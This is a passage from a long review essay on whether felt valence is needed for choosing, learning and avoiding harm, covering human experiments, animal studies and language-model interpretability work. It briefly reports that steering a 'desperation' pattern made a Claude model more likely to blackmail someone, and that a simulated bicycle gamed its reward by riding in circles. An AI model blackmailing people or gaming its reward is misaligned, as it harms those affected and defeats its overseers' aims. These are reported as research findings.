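A player who prunes at the large loss considers only the two sequences on the right and picks the one that totals 0. If the large loss is 140, she does half the work and still finds a sequence as good as any other. If it is 70, she misses the best sequence, which would have earned her 70 more. Pruning saves more work in longer plans, because pruning at the first of eight moves removes 128 sequences.

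Huys and colleagues compared several models of how people might have made their choices. A model in which people looked all the way ahead predicted 77% of the choices, and the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91%. In that model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. Volunteers pruned just as much in the groups where pruning cost them money as in the group where it cost nothing, so Huys and colleagues compare pruning to a reflex. Pigeons similarly keep pecking at a light that signals food, even if each peck cancels the food.

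People could sometimes overcome the tendency to prune. In a three-move problem, they accepted a loss of 70 to reach the win behind it, but they tended to avoid the same moves at the end of a five-move problem. Ordinary dislike of losses didn't explain the results. Volunteers gave a loss about 1.4 times the weight of a win of the same size, but including pruning in the model still improved its predictions after the researchers allowed for this.

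Volunteers with more symptoms of depression, all of them mild, pruned more after large losses. Dayan and Huys had earlier proposed that the brain chemical serotonin helps people break off unpleasant lines of thought. People prone to depression would rely heavily on this, and a drop in serotonin would then leave them exploring one bad possibility after another. People at risk would therefore prune more, but pruning would be reduced during depression itself. A 2022 follow-up, *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, didn't measure brain chemicals, so it couldn't test serotonin's proposed role.

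In the pruning experiment, Huys and colleagues inferred from people's choices that a large loss acted as a control signal, stopping the search. They didn't ask how it felt to think about losing 140. Imagining the loss may have been unpleasant, and the unpleasantness may have stopped people from thinking further. But a chess program can also abandon a line of play because its score is too low, so stopping the search doesn't by itself show that a feeling was involved.

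### Keeping a thought or dropping it

In a 2023 series of essays on valence, Byrnes proposed that something like pruning happens with every thought. He argued that the brain constantly assigns a positive or negative value to whatever someone is thinking. If the value is positive, the thought stays, and if the thought is a plan to do something now, the person does it. If the value is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. This would explain why people prune. The brain would drop the thought of losing 70 before the player got to the thought of winning 140. A player who thought of both moves together, as losing 70 to win 140, would give the whole thought a positive value and could act on it.

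Byrnes calls this signal "valence" and treats pleasure and displeasure separately. The thought of going to the dentist can have positive valence in his sense if the person keeps it in mind and picks up the phone, even though she expects nothing pleasant from the visit. His theory is therefore about a control signal that is closer to wanting than to liking.

In most theories of choice, people act on values, which influence feelings or are influenced by them. In *The affective gradient hypothesis* (2024), the psychologist Amitai Shenhav instead proposes that feelings are the only kind of value that drives action. In his view, the mind constantly represents possible future situations and how each would feel. Together these form a gradient, like the slope of a hillside, and people move towards the situations that would feel better. On this account, a smoker who turns down a cigarette is still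 acting on feelings rather than using reason to overcome them, because the prospect of pride tonight, say, or of fear at her next check-up outweighs the prospect of relief from smoking.

This theory is simple and explains where goals get their value. But it is hard to test, because almost any choice fits if we suppose that some expected feeling outweighed the others. The mother writing her will is a difficult case for the theory, since she expects to feel nothing when her children inherit. Shenhav could say that she wants the peace of mind she will have once she has signed it. That is probably part of her reason, but she would also get peace of mind from a will she wrongly believed to be valid, and she would still pay a lawyer to check hers.

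Expecting a feeling also differs from having one. Balleine and Dickinson's rats worked for a drink that would have disgusted them. If they were acting on an expected feeling, the expectation was wrong, and the experiment doesn't show that they felt anything while they worked. In the gambling study by Parr and colleagues, people's past feelings predicted their choices better than past payouts did, which is closer to the evidence Shenhav needs. But those feelings might have changed stored values, which people then used without feeling anything further.

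## Can the same work be done without feeling?

Each function proposed for valence has a rival explanation in which an unfelt process performs it. A stored value might guide a rat's choice, and a control signal might stop someone from thinking about a loss. Imagining these processes without feeling, as we can imagine a philosophical zombie, doesn't show how real brains work. Experiments on people are more useful, because people can report what they feel while their behaviour changes. Programs that learn from rewards and avoid losses offer a different kind of evidence, because engineers built them without working out how to make a program feel anything.

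### Faces too brief to notice

Pober's evidence for unconscious affect included an experiment reported in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the paper's first study, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, another face with a happy, angry or neutral expression appeared for 16 milliseconds. After eight such trials, the students rated their mood and poured themselves as much lemon-lime drink as they wanted. Some rated their mood first, and others drank first.

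For a student whose thirst was well above average, the researchers estimated these results:

| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. Their mood was slightly worse after happy faces, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty.

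In the second study, 29 students took a single sip and rated the drink. Thirsty students who did this right after the faces appeared would pay 38 cents for a can if the faces had been happy and 10 cents if they had been angry. A 20-item mood questionnaire again showed no change. In the 2005 results, the faces made no difference to how delicious or sweet the drink seemed, although according to Pober's summary, people found it tastier after happy faces. Winkielman and colleagues think the faces changed how much people wanted the drink rather than how much they liked it.

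The price result comes from only about half of a small group. Students who filled in the mood questionnaire before rating the drink offered nearly the same price after either kind of face (33 and 34 cents). So prices changed only among students whose mood the researchers had not measured immediately after the faces. In a later round of both studies, each student saw faces of the opposite kind, which had no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that the students' reactions had worn off by then.

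A later paper, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, gives some support to the original finding. Emotional faces in one experiment and emotional pictures in another shifted people's consumption in the expected direction. Whether people could see the faces made no significant difference.

Even if the effect is real, it may still depend largely on feelings. Thirst is unpleasant, and the faces had very little effect on people who weren't thirsty. At most, these studies could show that an unfelt influence can strengthen or weaken people's desire for a drink they already had a felt reason to want.

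### Did anyone see them?

To check that the faces were invisible, Winkielman and colleagues flashed some again afterwards and asked students to pick each one from a pair. The students were right 51.6% of the time in the first study and 54% in the second, close to the 50% they would have got by guessing.

Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues (2015) object in *Affective Processing Requires Awareness* that tests like this can miss occasional glimpses. People differ in how well they see brief images, and the same person may see one image but not the next. The researchers therefore ran five experiments with a total of 178 people. After every trial, some participants rated what they had seen.

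In the first experiment, people saw pictures of things like snakes, puppies, rotten food and desserts for between 10 and 80 milliseconds, followed by a jumbled pattern. In one block of trials they said whether each picture was pleasant or unpleasant, and in another whether it showed an animal or an object. The 18 people who also rated their awareness gave these percentages of correct answers:

| What they reported seeing | Pleasant or unpleasant | Animal or object |
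|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing at all | 51% | 50% |
| A glimpse of something | 63% | 67% |
| Something they thought they could identify | 91% | 94% |
| The picture, clearly | 96% | 97% |

People were guessing when they saw nothing. When they saw a picture well, they recognised an animal about 60 milliseconds faster than they judged whether the picture was pleasant. This difference counts against the idea that the brain judges whether something is good or bad before working out what it is.

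People might still react to an unseen picture without being able to answer questions about it. To test this, Lähteenmäki and colleagues used priming, in which a briefly shown picture makes people quicker to classify the next one if both are pleasant or both unpleasant. Pictures shown for 80 milliseconds had this effect, but pictures that people reported not seeing did not. Lähteenmäki, Kauramäki and colleagues (2019), in *Auditory affective processing requires awareness*, reached the same conclusion about wordless vocal expressions of emotion.

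The priming results are weaker than the title of the 2015 paper suggests. Only 16 people in each priming experiment rated their awareness, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2020), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, add that 10 milliseconds may be too short for a picture to affect anyone, while 80 is long enough for most people to see it. They showed pictures for 20, 40 or 60 milliseconds and found priming from pictures that people reported no awareness of. They also found it in the 2015 data after separating the effect of how long a picture appeared from that of how well people said they saw it.

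Part of the disagreement is over whether glimpsing a picture counts as being aware of it. Wentura and colleagues argue that someone who glimpses something but can't say what it was isn't aware of its content, and so isn't aware of anything that could make it pleasant or unpleasant. They also calculate that in the 2015 priming experiments, people reported at least a glimpse on 24% to 59% of the trials that had no picture. This is a good reason not to treat every reported glimpse as awareness, but it also shows that the reports both sides depend on are unreliable.

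### Seeing the cue and feeling the reward

Being aware of a picture is also different from feeling something about it. Anyone can classify a photograph of a snake as unpleasant just by knowing that people generally dislike snakes. Itkes and Kron, whose work Williams cites, call this knowledge semantic valence. The tasks in the 2015 experiments could have depended entirely on it. If so, the experiments show that people have to be aware of a picture to classify it, but not that they have to feel anything.

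Studies of learning leave a similar gap. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn from symbols they couldn't see. On each trial, a hidden symbol appeared and the participant chose whether to take a risk. Taking it won money after one symbol and lost money after another, and people gradually made better choices.

Lina Skora and colleagues doubted that this learning was unconscious. In 2021 they reported experiments in which people failed to learn the right responses to symbols they couldn't see. In 2023 they published a registered replication of the 2008 study, for which a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. When they repeated the original design, people again seemed to learn, but the researchers could not establish that everyone had been unaware of the symbols. In a second experiment, they adjusted the display to each person's threshold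 and asked about awareness after every trial, so they could discard the trials on which someone had seen the symbol. The remaining trials gave evidence against unconscious learning.

These results make it doubtful that people can learn which action to take from a cue they never notice. But only the symbols were hidden, and people could still see whether they had won or lost money and presumably enjoyed winning. Perhaps people have to be aware of a symbol to connect it with a choice and a later result, however that result feels. To find out whether a reward has to feel good for people to learn from it, researchers would need to leave the symbol visible and remove the pleasure of winning. That is much harder than hiding a symbol, because flashing up a jumbled pattern doesn't stop people from enjoying a win.

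### When people report no feeling

The drink experiment seems closer to what we need, since it changed behaviour while reported mood stayed the same. But people can fail to report feelings they have, and mood may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, give the example of a baby's charm, which parents experience as a quality of the baby rather than as a warm feeling in themselves. Happy faces may likewise have made the drink seem more inviting without changing anyone's mood.

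The ratings of deliciousness stayed the same, which counts somewhat against this explanation. They don't rule it out, because the students in the first study poured the drink before they tasted it, and a drink can look inviting without tasting better. Zhang and Winkielman leave open whether the faces changed how people consciously experienced the drink or influenced people without changing any experience of good or bad. They also say strong claims about unconscious affect need careful tests and replication.

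The body can also produce part of an emotional response without the usual feeling. When researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala, eight patients had bodily changes associated with emotion, such as a faster heartbeat, but only one reported fear. This is weaker evidence for unfelt valence, because a fast heartbeat can accompany excitement or exercise as well as fear.

In another study, Shaham and Aviezer repeatedly showed people happy and angry body postures and asked them to frown when they saw a particular background colour. People frowned faster when the colour appeared behind an angry posture. This effect lasted throughout the experiment, while their pleasure at the happy postures faded. Zhang and Winkielman conclude that the feelings didn't cause the faster frowning. However, the pleasure was a response to happy postures and the faster frowning was a response to angry ones, so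 the two could have had different causes.

### Programs that learn from penalties

Learning without any apparent feeling is much easier to find in a machine. Suppose a program moves around a grid and loses points whenever it lands on a certain square. It adjusts the value it assigns to each move using the prediction error, δ, and soon stops making the moves that lead there. A person could do the same calculations with a pencil, and nothing in them seems to require that losing points feels bad.

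Moncoucy and colleagues accept that a simple program of this kind can maximise its reward, and that we can call this its goal. They deny that it cares about the reward, which matters only because of the responses it triggers. They allow that something could perform every function they attribute to experience without having any experience, but they treat this as a purely logical possibility, or one that would require a different evolutionary history. That view seems too strong for the simplest functions, because the program on the grid already exists and learns to avoid a penalty. If the nematode feels nothing when it weighs a smell of food against a harmful barrier, evolution has also produced a creature that makes simple trade-offs without feeling.

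But these are small parts of what valence does for people. The program can't take a painkiller and doesn't have to compare a sore leg with a week of loneliness. Language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further as assistants, can handle a far wider range of situations. This makes them a more interesting test, but also makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

### A game with imaginary pain

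Trade-off tests began with Cabanac's and Elwood's work on animals, and the version for language models is a text game. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, researchers told nine models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3. Choosing 3 earned the most points, but the researchers told the models it would also cause momentary pain. They varied how bad they said the pain would be and ran each version 50 times. In another version, they told the models that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

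When the instructions didn't mention pain or pleasure, every model always chose 3. Four of the nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, made at least one clear trade-off. They mostly tried to score points when the promised pain or pleasure was mild, and mostly gave up points once it was strong enough. Other models behaved less like animals. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even mild pain but tended to ignore pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but only 8% when it was "excruciating".

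These models are now old, and newer ones might be more consistent. The main difficulty would remain, because the pain was only a word in the instructions, whereas Elwood's crabs received real shocks. A novelist can decide that a character would give up a prize to avoid agony without being in any pain herself. The researchers conclude that some models may represent how strongly pleasure and pain motivate people, but they say that the game does not test whether a model feels anything.

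### Looking inside language models

Four studies from 2026 looked for something more like valence in the models' internal activity. Williams assesses how much of valence's role they found.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and found a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The patterns differed mainly along one scale, which matched people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the activity shifted along this scale as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

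When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone. Strengthening either the happy pattern or the sad one made blackmail less likely, so it didn't depend simply on where the model was between pleasant and unpleasant. The researchers never changed activity along the main scale itself. The model also uses the same patterns for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. Williams points out that being in pain is very different from believing that someone else is, and he thinks these patterns may be closer to beliefs about emotions than to emotions.

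Han, Izmailov and Chalmers trained a small model to navigate a maze described in text, where squares marked with one emoji earned a reward and squares marked with another carried a penalty. The model developed nearly opposite patterns of activity for the two, forming the ends of a scale. Activity along this scale also tracked success and failure on unrelated tasks, such as maths problems. Strengthening the penalty pattern made the model less confident in its answers and more likely to refuse requests, and could make it second-guess itself repeatedly. It had the same effects in a copy of the model that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used a scale that already existed.

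Williams accepts that this scale may track how well the model is doing at its task. But people often succeed without feeling pleasure or feel pleasure without succeeding, and the scale only weakly matched the pleasant-to-unpleasant scale for emotions (a similarity of 0.12, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). There is also no evidence that the model learned from these patterns. The training procedure calculated the reward outside the model and used it to adjust the model's connections directly. The model could therefore learn to avoid the penalty without any internal state that registered the penalty as bad.

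Ren and colleagues studied preferences in 56 models. They gave each model pairs of earlier conversations, presented as its own, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The answers were consistent enough to place the conversations on a single scale. In 12 models, the researchers could also predict preferences from internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as well as from a scale fitted to the answers (84.6%). Models that were allowed to end conversations tended to end those that ranked low on this scale, although the link was much stronger in some models than in others.

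This is closer to an animal escaping from something unpleasant. However, training may have taught the models that abusive or dangerous conversations are inappropriate. That could lead them both to end such a conversation and to say it made them unhappy. Ren and colleagues didn't alter the internal activity to see whether that activity caused the models to leave, and they didn't test whether a model would prolong a conversation it ranked highly.

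Gilg and colleagues did alter the activity. They found a pattern that tracked which tasks a model preferred, and by strengthening it they could get the model to choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. Williams considers this the best evidence so far that a language model compares options on a common scale when choosing. The effect appeared in one model, Gemma-3-27B, but not in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the pattern left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the pattern is at most part of what produces them. The preferences changed when the model took on a different character, which makes it hard to tell whether they belong to the model or to a role it is playing.

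### What nobody has tested

None of the studies shows that a model acts to change its own internal state, as someone with a headache does by taking a pill. Ren and colleagues came close by letting models choose repeatedly among doors that led to different images, including some designed to be as attractive as possible. The models settled on the door with the most attractive images. But this choice directly changed only the images they received, and their internal state changed as a result.

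Williams proposes a more direct test with three buttons. One would shift the model's activity towards the supposedly pleasant end of a scale, one would shift it the other way, and one would do nothing. The model wouldn't be told which was which. If the scale works like valence, the model should keep pressing the first button, and should press it more when it starts from an unpleasant state. It would write nothing between presses, since it might otherwise identify the buttons from the tone of its own text.

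He suggests a similar test of learning. Researchers would let an untrained model explore the maze and shift its activity up the scale after a good move and down after a bad one, with no other feedback. A model that learned the maze this way, and kept avoiding the bad squares after the shifts stopped, would be using the scale as a teaching signal. Researchers also haven't tested whether these scales affect attention and memory as moods do, or whether a model in a supposedly bad state interprets ambiguous situations more gloomily. On present evidence, language models have some internal states that resemble valence in some ways, but no study has shown that any of them does most of what valence does for an animal.

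### What a machine could prove

A system that did the work of valence and certainly felt nothing would show that the work doesn't require feeling, but feelings could still play a part in how animals do it. Pigeons need feathers to fly even though aeroplanes don't. A robot cook might cool a burnt hand and check the stove next time because of an unfelt damage signal, while a human cook does both because her hand hurts.

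We also don't know whether language models feel anything. Suppose a future model passed all of Williams's tests. Someone who was sure it had no experiences would take this as proof that functional valence can exist without feeling, but someone who thinks the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness might conclude that the model could feel pleasure. The test results would fit both views, so they couldn't settle which was right.

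Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their review of animal suffering, *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*. They stop treating a function as sufficient evidence that an animal feels once engineers can build it into a machine, unless there is independent evidence that the machine feels something. But they don't assume that the machine is unconscious, and they add that the function might still be necessary for consciousness in a living brain.

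We can be fairly confident that the program on the grid feels nothing, but it does very little of what valence does for an animal. A machine that did nearly all of it would be a much better test of whether feeling is necessary, though we would also have more reason to wonder whether it felt something.

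## What could a feeling add to a signal?

A program that learns to avoid penalties needs a signal that something has gone wrong, but the signal doesn't have to hurt. An Open University course text on consciousness gives the example of a robot called Cog. Pain may move us to pull away from something hot, but a programmer could make Cog avoid it too, without giving it any pain. Several recent proposals try to explain what the hurting adds in an animal. We can test each one by imagining that an unfelt state with the same causes and effects replaces the feeling, and asking what the animal would lose according to the proposal.

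This test is hard to pass because an unfelt state with all the same effects would, by definition, leave the animal's behaviour unchanged. A proposal can pass only by showing that no unfelt state could have those effects, or by naming a loss that isn't a change in behaviour. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes conscious inessentialism as the view that most behaviour doesn't require consciousness. Failing the test would fit that view, but it wouldn't imply epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effects.

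### Pain as the price of a plan

Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) argue in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* that the jobs usually given to pain require only information, so if pain hurts for a reason, the reason must be something else. A reflex gets the hand off a hot stove. To avoid the stove next time, an animal needs only a record that touching it caused damage. Programs already solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which actions led to an outcome. Even motivation seems possible without feeling, since engineers can give a self-driving car a reward function that favours avoiding danger and directly drives its actions.

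Their alternative comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle. A large tail is such a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry one, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of quality. Zahavi thought that burdens could also keep signals reliable inside a single body. The body's parts gain nothing from misleading one another because they share the same fate, but a burden can also guard against mistakes. In 2014 he and two colleagues suggested that this is why some of the chemicals neurons use to communicate are toxic to them, since a neuron that can tolerate its own signals is probably healthy.

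Kolodny and colleagues apply this idea to choosing between plans. Suppose a walker has pushed her arm into a bramble bush to reach some blackberries, and the thorns are scratching her. In their model, separate processes in her brain each promote one plan. Each process has an account that represents how much confidence the plan deserves, which is different from how much reward it has earned. To compete for control of her arm, every process has to pay the same cost up front, and that cost is what she feels as pain. In this example, the numbers and the exact rules are invented. Each scratch costs 4, and a plan drops out when it can't pay:

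| Plan | Starting balance | After one scratch | After two scratches | If the berries are sweet | If the berries are sour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep reaching | 10 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Pull the arm out | 7 | 3 | 3 (out) | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch a stick | 2 | 2 (out) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the second scratch, reaching is the only plan left, so the walker keeps reaching. If the berries are sweet, her pleasure adds 9 to that plan's account, and she will be more willing to put up with thorns at the next bush. If they are sour, the plan loses another 1, which leaves it with less than either of the other two plans. A plan that regularly inspires more confidence than it deserves will eventually exhaust its account.

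In this model, pain increases the support that any plan needs before the walker acts on it. It doesn't itself push her to pull her arm out. That would help explain how someone can carry a painfully hot pot back to the stove instead of dropping it. The model fits less well with the mice in Corder's laboratory, which licked and guarded their paws less when the researchers silenced cells involved in the unpleasantness of pain. If that unpleasantness holds back every plan, removing it should have made licking and guarding more likely. Kolodny and colleagues could reply that the silenced cells also carried the separate information that motivates an animal to tend a wound.

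The main prediction is about loops of neurons that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. Anatomists have found about 50 distinct channels in this system in mice, and Kolodny and colleagues think that such loops hold the competing plans. If they are right, researchers should find activity there that tracks each plan's balance, falling with pain and rising with the pleasure of success, and that is distinct from the signals for reward and reward prediction error. Kolodny and colleagues also predict that a learning program would perform better with a penalty of this kind, though they warn researchers to be careful not to create artificial suffering.

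If the program did perform better, subtracting 4 from each account would have screened out the weak plans, and the subtraction doesn't require pain. Similarly, the peacock's tail works as a signal whether or not it is unpleasant to carry. Kolodny and colleagues rejected motivation and credit assignment as the special function of pain because information is enough for both. Information seems to be enough for keeping accounts too.

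They anticipate the question of why this penalty should feel like anything. They reply that their subject is the function of pain, and that several theories of consciousness, including their own, identify feeling with a certain kind of activity in the system. They also concede that a brain might do just as well by simply suppressing any plan that had led to damage. Early animals may have managed without pain until a system that included it evolved and could not easily be reversed. They compare this to the begging of nestlings, which can persist despite the burden it places on them because a chick that stopped would lose food to siblings that were still competing. On this account, some animals happen to use pain to keep their plans reliable, and others might use something else.

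### When the measure becomes the goal

Peahens can judge a peacock's fitness from his tail, but the peacock learns nothing from it. Moncoucy and colleagues contrast such public signals with private ones, like thirst, which inform only the animal that has them. They suggest that felt valence began as a rough private signal of fitness. They accept that this suggestion fails the replacement test, because an unfelt signal could have carried the same information. Their argument for feeling is based on what happens once an animal has such a signal.

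Moncoucy and colleagues use sugar as an example. Our ancestors had large brains to feed and lived where energy was scarce, so an animal that enjoyed sweetness and sought it out would usually have been better nourished, even though it was seeking the pleasure rather than the energy. Now that sugar is cheap, people keep seeking the pleasure even when it damages their health. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They conclude that some behaviour makes sense only if we mention the experience. For example, people eat ice cream to enjoy it, and hardly anyone eats it to stimulate their opioid receptors.

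This argument develops one that Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry made in *Consciousness matters* (2022). They point out that a drip can nourish a patient as well as a meal can, but that eating has a value of its own, even when the food is bad. They imagine a slug that feels nothing and ranks foods by their nutrients. If the slug began to have experiences, it could like or dislike a food regardless of what the food did for its body. They argue that this gives conscious animals an extra freedom, which explains why people make music, invent recipes and go BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings). It may also explain why crows sledge down roofs.

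However, a system can also follow unfelt signals in a way that defeats their purpose. The simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles maximised its rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage, and presumably it felt nothing. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry would reply that the rewards meant nothing to the bicycle. They ask whether anyone would work for money they could never spend, just to watch their bank balance grow. Most people wouldn't, but the bicycle program did something very similar, so a system can evidently pursue a reward without caring about it.

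Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also discuss an offer imagined by the philosopher Charles Siewert. In exchange for a large reward, you would become a philosophical zombie and carry on with your life exactly as you do now. They think most people would refuse, except perhaps to save someone they love or to cure cancer. This is good evidence that people value experience for its own sake, but much weaker evidence that experience affects what they do, because a zombie that functioned exactly like you would also refuse and give the same reasons. They say elsewhere that zombies would have no motivation to do anything at all. That can't be true of Siewert's zombies, since someone with no motivation would not carry on as before.

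A real patient, known as TN, provides more useful evidence because he seemed to have an ability without the usual experience. Strokes destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides, leaving him blind by ordinary standards. He could still walk down a long corridor without hitting the obstacles researchers had put there. Even after they told him he had done this, he needed a guide in everyday life. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry conclude that without visual experience he was unwilling to use the sight he had. But his remaining sight may just have been too poor to trust in a busy street, and his case concerns the experience of seeing rather than pleasure or pain.

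Moncoucy and colleagues also cite Skora's studies as evidence that people seem to need consciousness even for simple learning from rewards, but those studies hid the cue, not the pleasure of winning. The remaining claim is that someone who lost all feeling would lose everything that makes life worth living to her. Few people would dispute that, but natural selection can favour feeling only for its effects on survival and reproduction. The theory also works better for pleasure than for pain. A thrill can become a goal, but pain doesn't need to become one, and Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry admit that they have no satisfactory role for chronic pain.

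### Free to ignore an injury

Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, argue that certain animals need pain, but they first describe animals that could do without it. If an animal always follows rules of the form "in state S, do X", those rules already determine whether it tends a wound or keeps fighting. Pain would add nothing, even if the rules are very complicated and change as the animal gets used to a stimulus.

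But an animal that predicts the results of several actions and chooses the one it values most can leave a wound untended, and might do so too often. Farnsworth and Elwood think that it needs a strong motive to give the injury priority, and that pain would provide one while still letting the animal choose something more urgent, such as escaping from a predator. An oyster, which spends its adult life fixed to a hard surface and has few options, might not benefit from pain.

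Farnsworth and Elwood propose that an animal's brain keeps a model of the animal and compares the animal's present state with the state it seeks. Serious damage creates a large gap between the two, which puts the self-model into a particular state. That state triggers hormones that make it easier to start escaping or guarding the injury and harder to start anything else. Farnsworth and Elwood hold that pain is what it is like to be in that state.

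A brain could do this without being very large. If each of *n* neurons is either on or off, they have 2ⁿ possible states. One network learned its way through a maze with 70 artificial neurons, which have 2⁷⁰ states, or more than 10²¹. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and just 1% of them would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹.

Farnsworth and Elwood also look for animals whose responses to harm aren't fixed. Elwood and Appel gave 123 hermit crabs the same shock treatment inside their shells. Sixty-two stayed in and 61 got out. Of those that left, 29 groomed the part of the body that was shocked. Four crabs tried to climb the wall, and three rapped on the shell as if fighting another crab for it. All but four of the crabs that left eventually went back in. Hermit crabs therefore have several possible responses, but this doesn't show that any one crab was free to choose among them, since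 each might have been following its own rule.

An experiment with land hermit crabs is better evidence that they look ahead. The researchers attached plastic plates to the crabs' shells and sent them down a corridor with obstacles. The crabs turned their shells far enough to get the plates through on their first attempt, before bumping into anything.

In another experiment, injured squid that faced signs of a predator tried harder to escape. They survived almost twice as often as squid injured under anaesthetic. This suggests that something about the experience of injury protected them, but an anaesthetic can block nociception as well as pain, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible.

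The obvious objection is that a chess program also looks ahead. It reaches positions nobody has seen, scores each one on a single scale, and plays the move that scores best. Its programmers can make losing the queen count so heavily that the program gives it up only for something worth more. An animal's brain could weight an untended wound in the same way. The wound would then have priority without controlling everything the animal did, which is the role Farnsworth and Elwood give to pain.

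They accept that a fixed program could anticipate the future, and could even use a signal that acts on the whole system, without needing pain. They deny that such a program could replace genuine evaluation, partly because evaluation involves an indeterminate number of states and partly because it belongs to the whole animal rather than to any of its parts. But their own estimates show that the number of states, though very large, is definite, and the network that learned the maze was artificial. Even if only a whole animal can evaluate its options, a further argument is needed to show that it must feel something to do so.

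### Mattering to oneself

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that an animal without sensations would lack a self. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), he bases this view on blindsight, the ability to use visual information without having visual sensations. In the 1960s, his supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey called Helen, who then seemed completely blind. Humphrey began to play with her and reward her for any attempt to use her eyes. Seven years later, she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, but when she was upset, she stumbled about as though in the dark.

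Weiskrantz then tested a man known as DB, who had lost half of his field of vision after brain surgery. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess, he could say where an object was and what shape it was. His success astonished him, and he didn't regard it as his own doing.

Humphrey explains this by separating perception, which is about the outside world, from sensation, which is about what is happening to me and how I feel about it. He suggests that sensation began as a movement. An early sea creature wriggled in one way to accept a stimulus and in another to reject it. Its descendants kept a copy of the commands for these movements, which served as a record of what the stimulus meant for them. Later, when the movements were no longer useful, the commands went to the brain's map of the body instead of to the muscles. This created a self-sustaining loop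 of activity, and Humphrey thinks such loops give sensations their duration and their special quality. He admits that the story is at best partly right.

Humphrey argues that if someone with blindsight doesn't feel that his sight belongs to him, a person with no sensations at all would have no sense of self. In his view, sensations made animals matter to themselves. They could then recognise that others had selves too, and use their own feelings to work out what others felt. This would have helped them look after themselves and live in groups.

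Humphrey quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that, as far as anyone knows, our conscious minds do nothing they couldn't do just as well unconsciously. He agrees with Fodor about much behaviour. He thinks bees, frogs and octopuses have "cognitive consciousness", in which the brain combines information to make intelligent decisions, but feel nothing. In his view, feeling may have begun with warm-blooded animals, about 200 million years ago. Nerve signals travel about 5% faster for each degree of warming, so raising a brain from 15 °C to 37 °C makes them about 2.9 times as fast (1.05²²). Faster signals would have helped the loops keep going.

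Humphrey disagrees with Farnsworth and Elwood, who treat a crab's flexible choices as a sign of pain. He thinks an animal can make intelligent choices without feeling anything. If he is right, bees weigh heat against sugar without feeling either one, and making trade-offs can't be what feeling is for.

We can apply the replacement test to Humphrey's account by imagining a chimpanzee with no sensations. Its brain records, without feeling, that a certain body is its own, that injury to this body is bad, and that other chimpanzees have similar bodies. It would have reason to protect itself and could predict what would frighten its companions. Humphrey would say that the chimpanzee didn't matter to itself. But he also says that feeling must have affected survival for natural selection to favour it, so he needs some behaviour that the unfelt record could not produce. He suggests looking for animals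 that seek out sensations for their own sake, carry a sense of identity through time, and understand what others feel. He accepts that none of these would settle the matter, and the imagined chimpanzee might do at least the last two.

TN's case also weakens the argument from blindsight. When Humphrey examined him, TN said he had no visual sensations anywhere, but he commented without prompting on the movements and colours in front of him. He seemed well aware of what he was seeing. Humphrey suggests that patients like DB don't recognise their blindsight because they still have normal vision on the other side, which dominates. If so, DB may have disowned his sight because of this imbalance rather than a lack of sensations.

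DB had also lost only part of his vision. He could presumably still feel pain and pleasure, so his case is little evidence of what would happen to someone who felt neither. Pain asymbolia is a closer match, but on Bain's account the patients' pain stopped being unpleasant because they had stopped caring about their bodies. Humphrey's argument requires the caring to depend on the feeling instead.

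## Do these explanations answer the hard problem or set it aside?

The hard problem is to explain why any brain process comes with a feeling. Most researchers who study the role of pain and pleasure don't address this question, usually on purpose. Some assume the feeling exists and study its effects, some leave open whether there is a feeling, and others hold that the feeling and the brain process are the same thing.

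### Ways around the question

Fitch and colleagues take the feeling as given and ask Dennett's question, "And then what happens?" Biologists can test the answers. If a theory links consciousness to some ability, they can find out which species have that ability and when they use it. But an account that assumes a burn hurts can't explain why it hurts. It may not even show that the pain itself causes a person to cool the burn under a tap.

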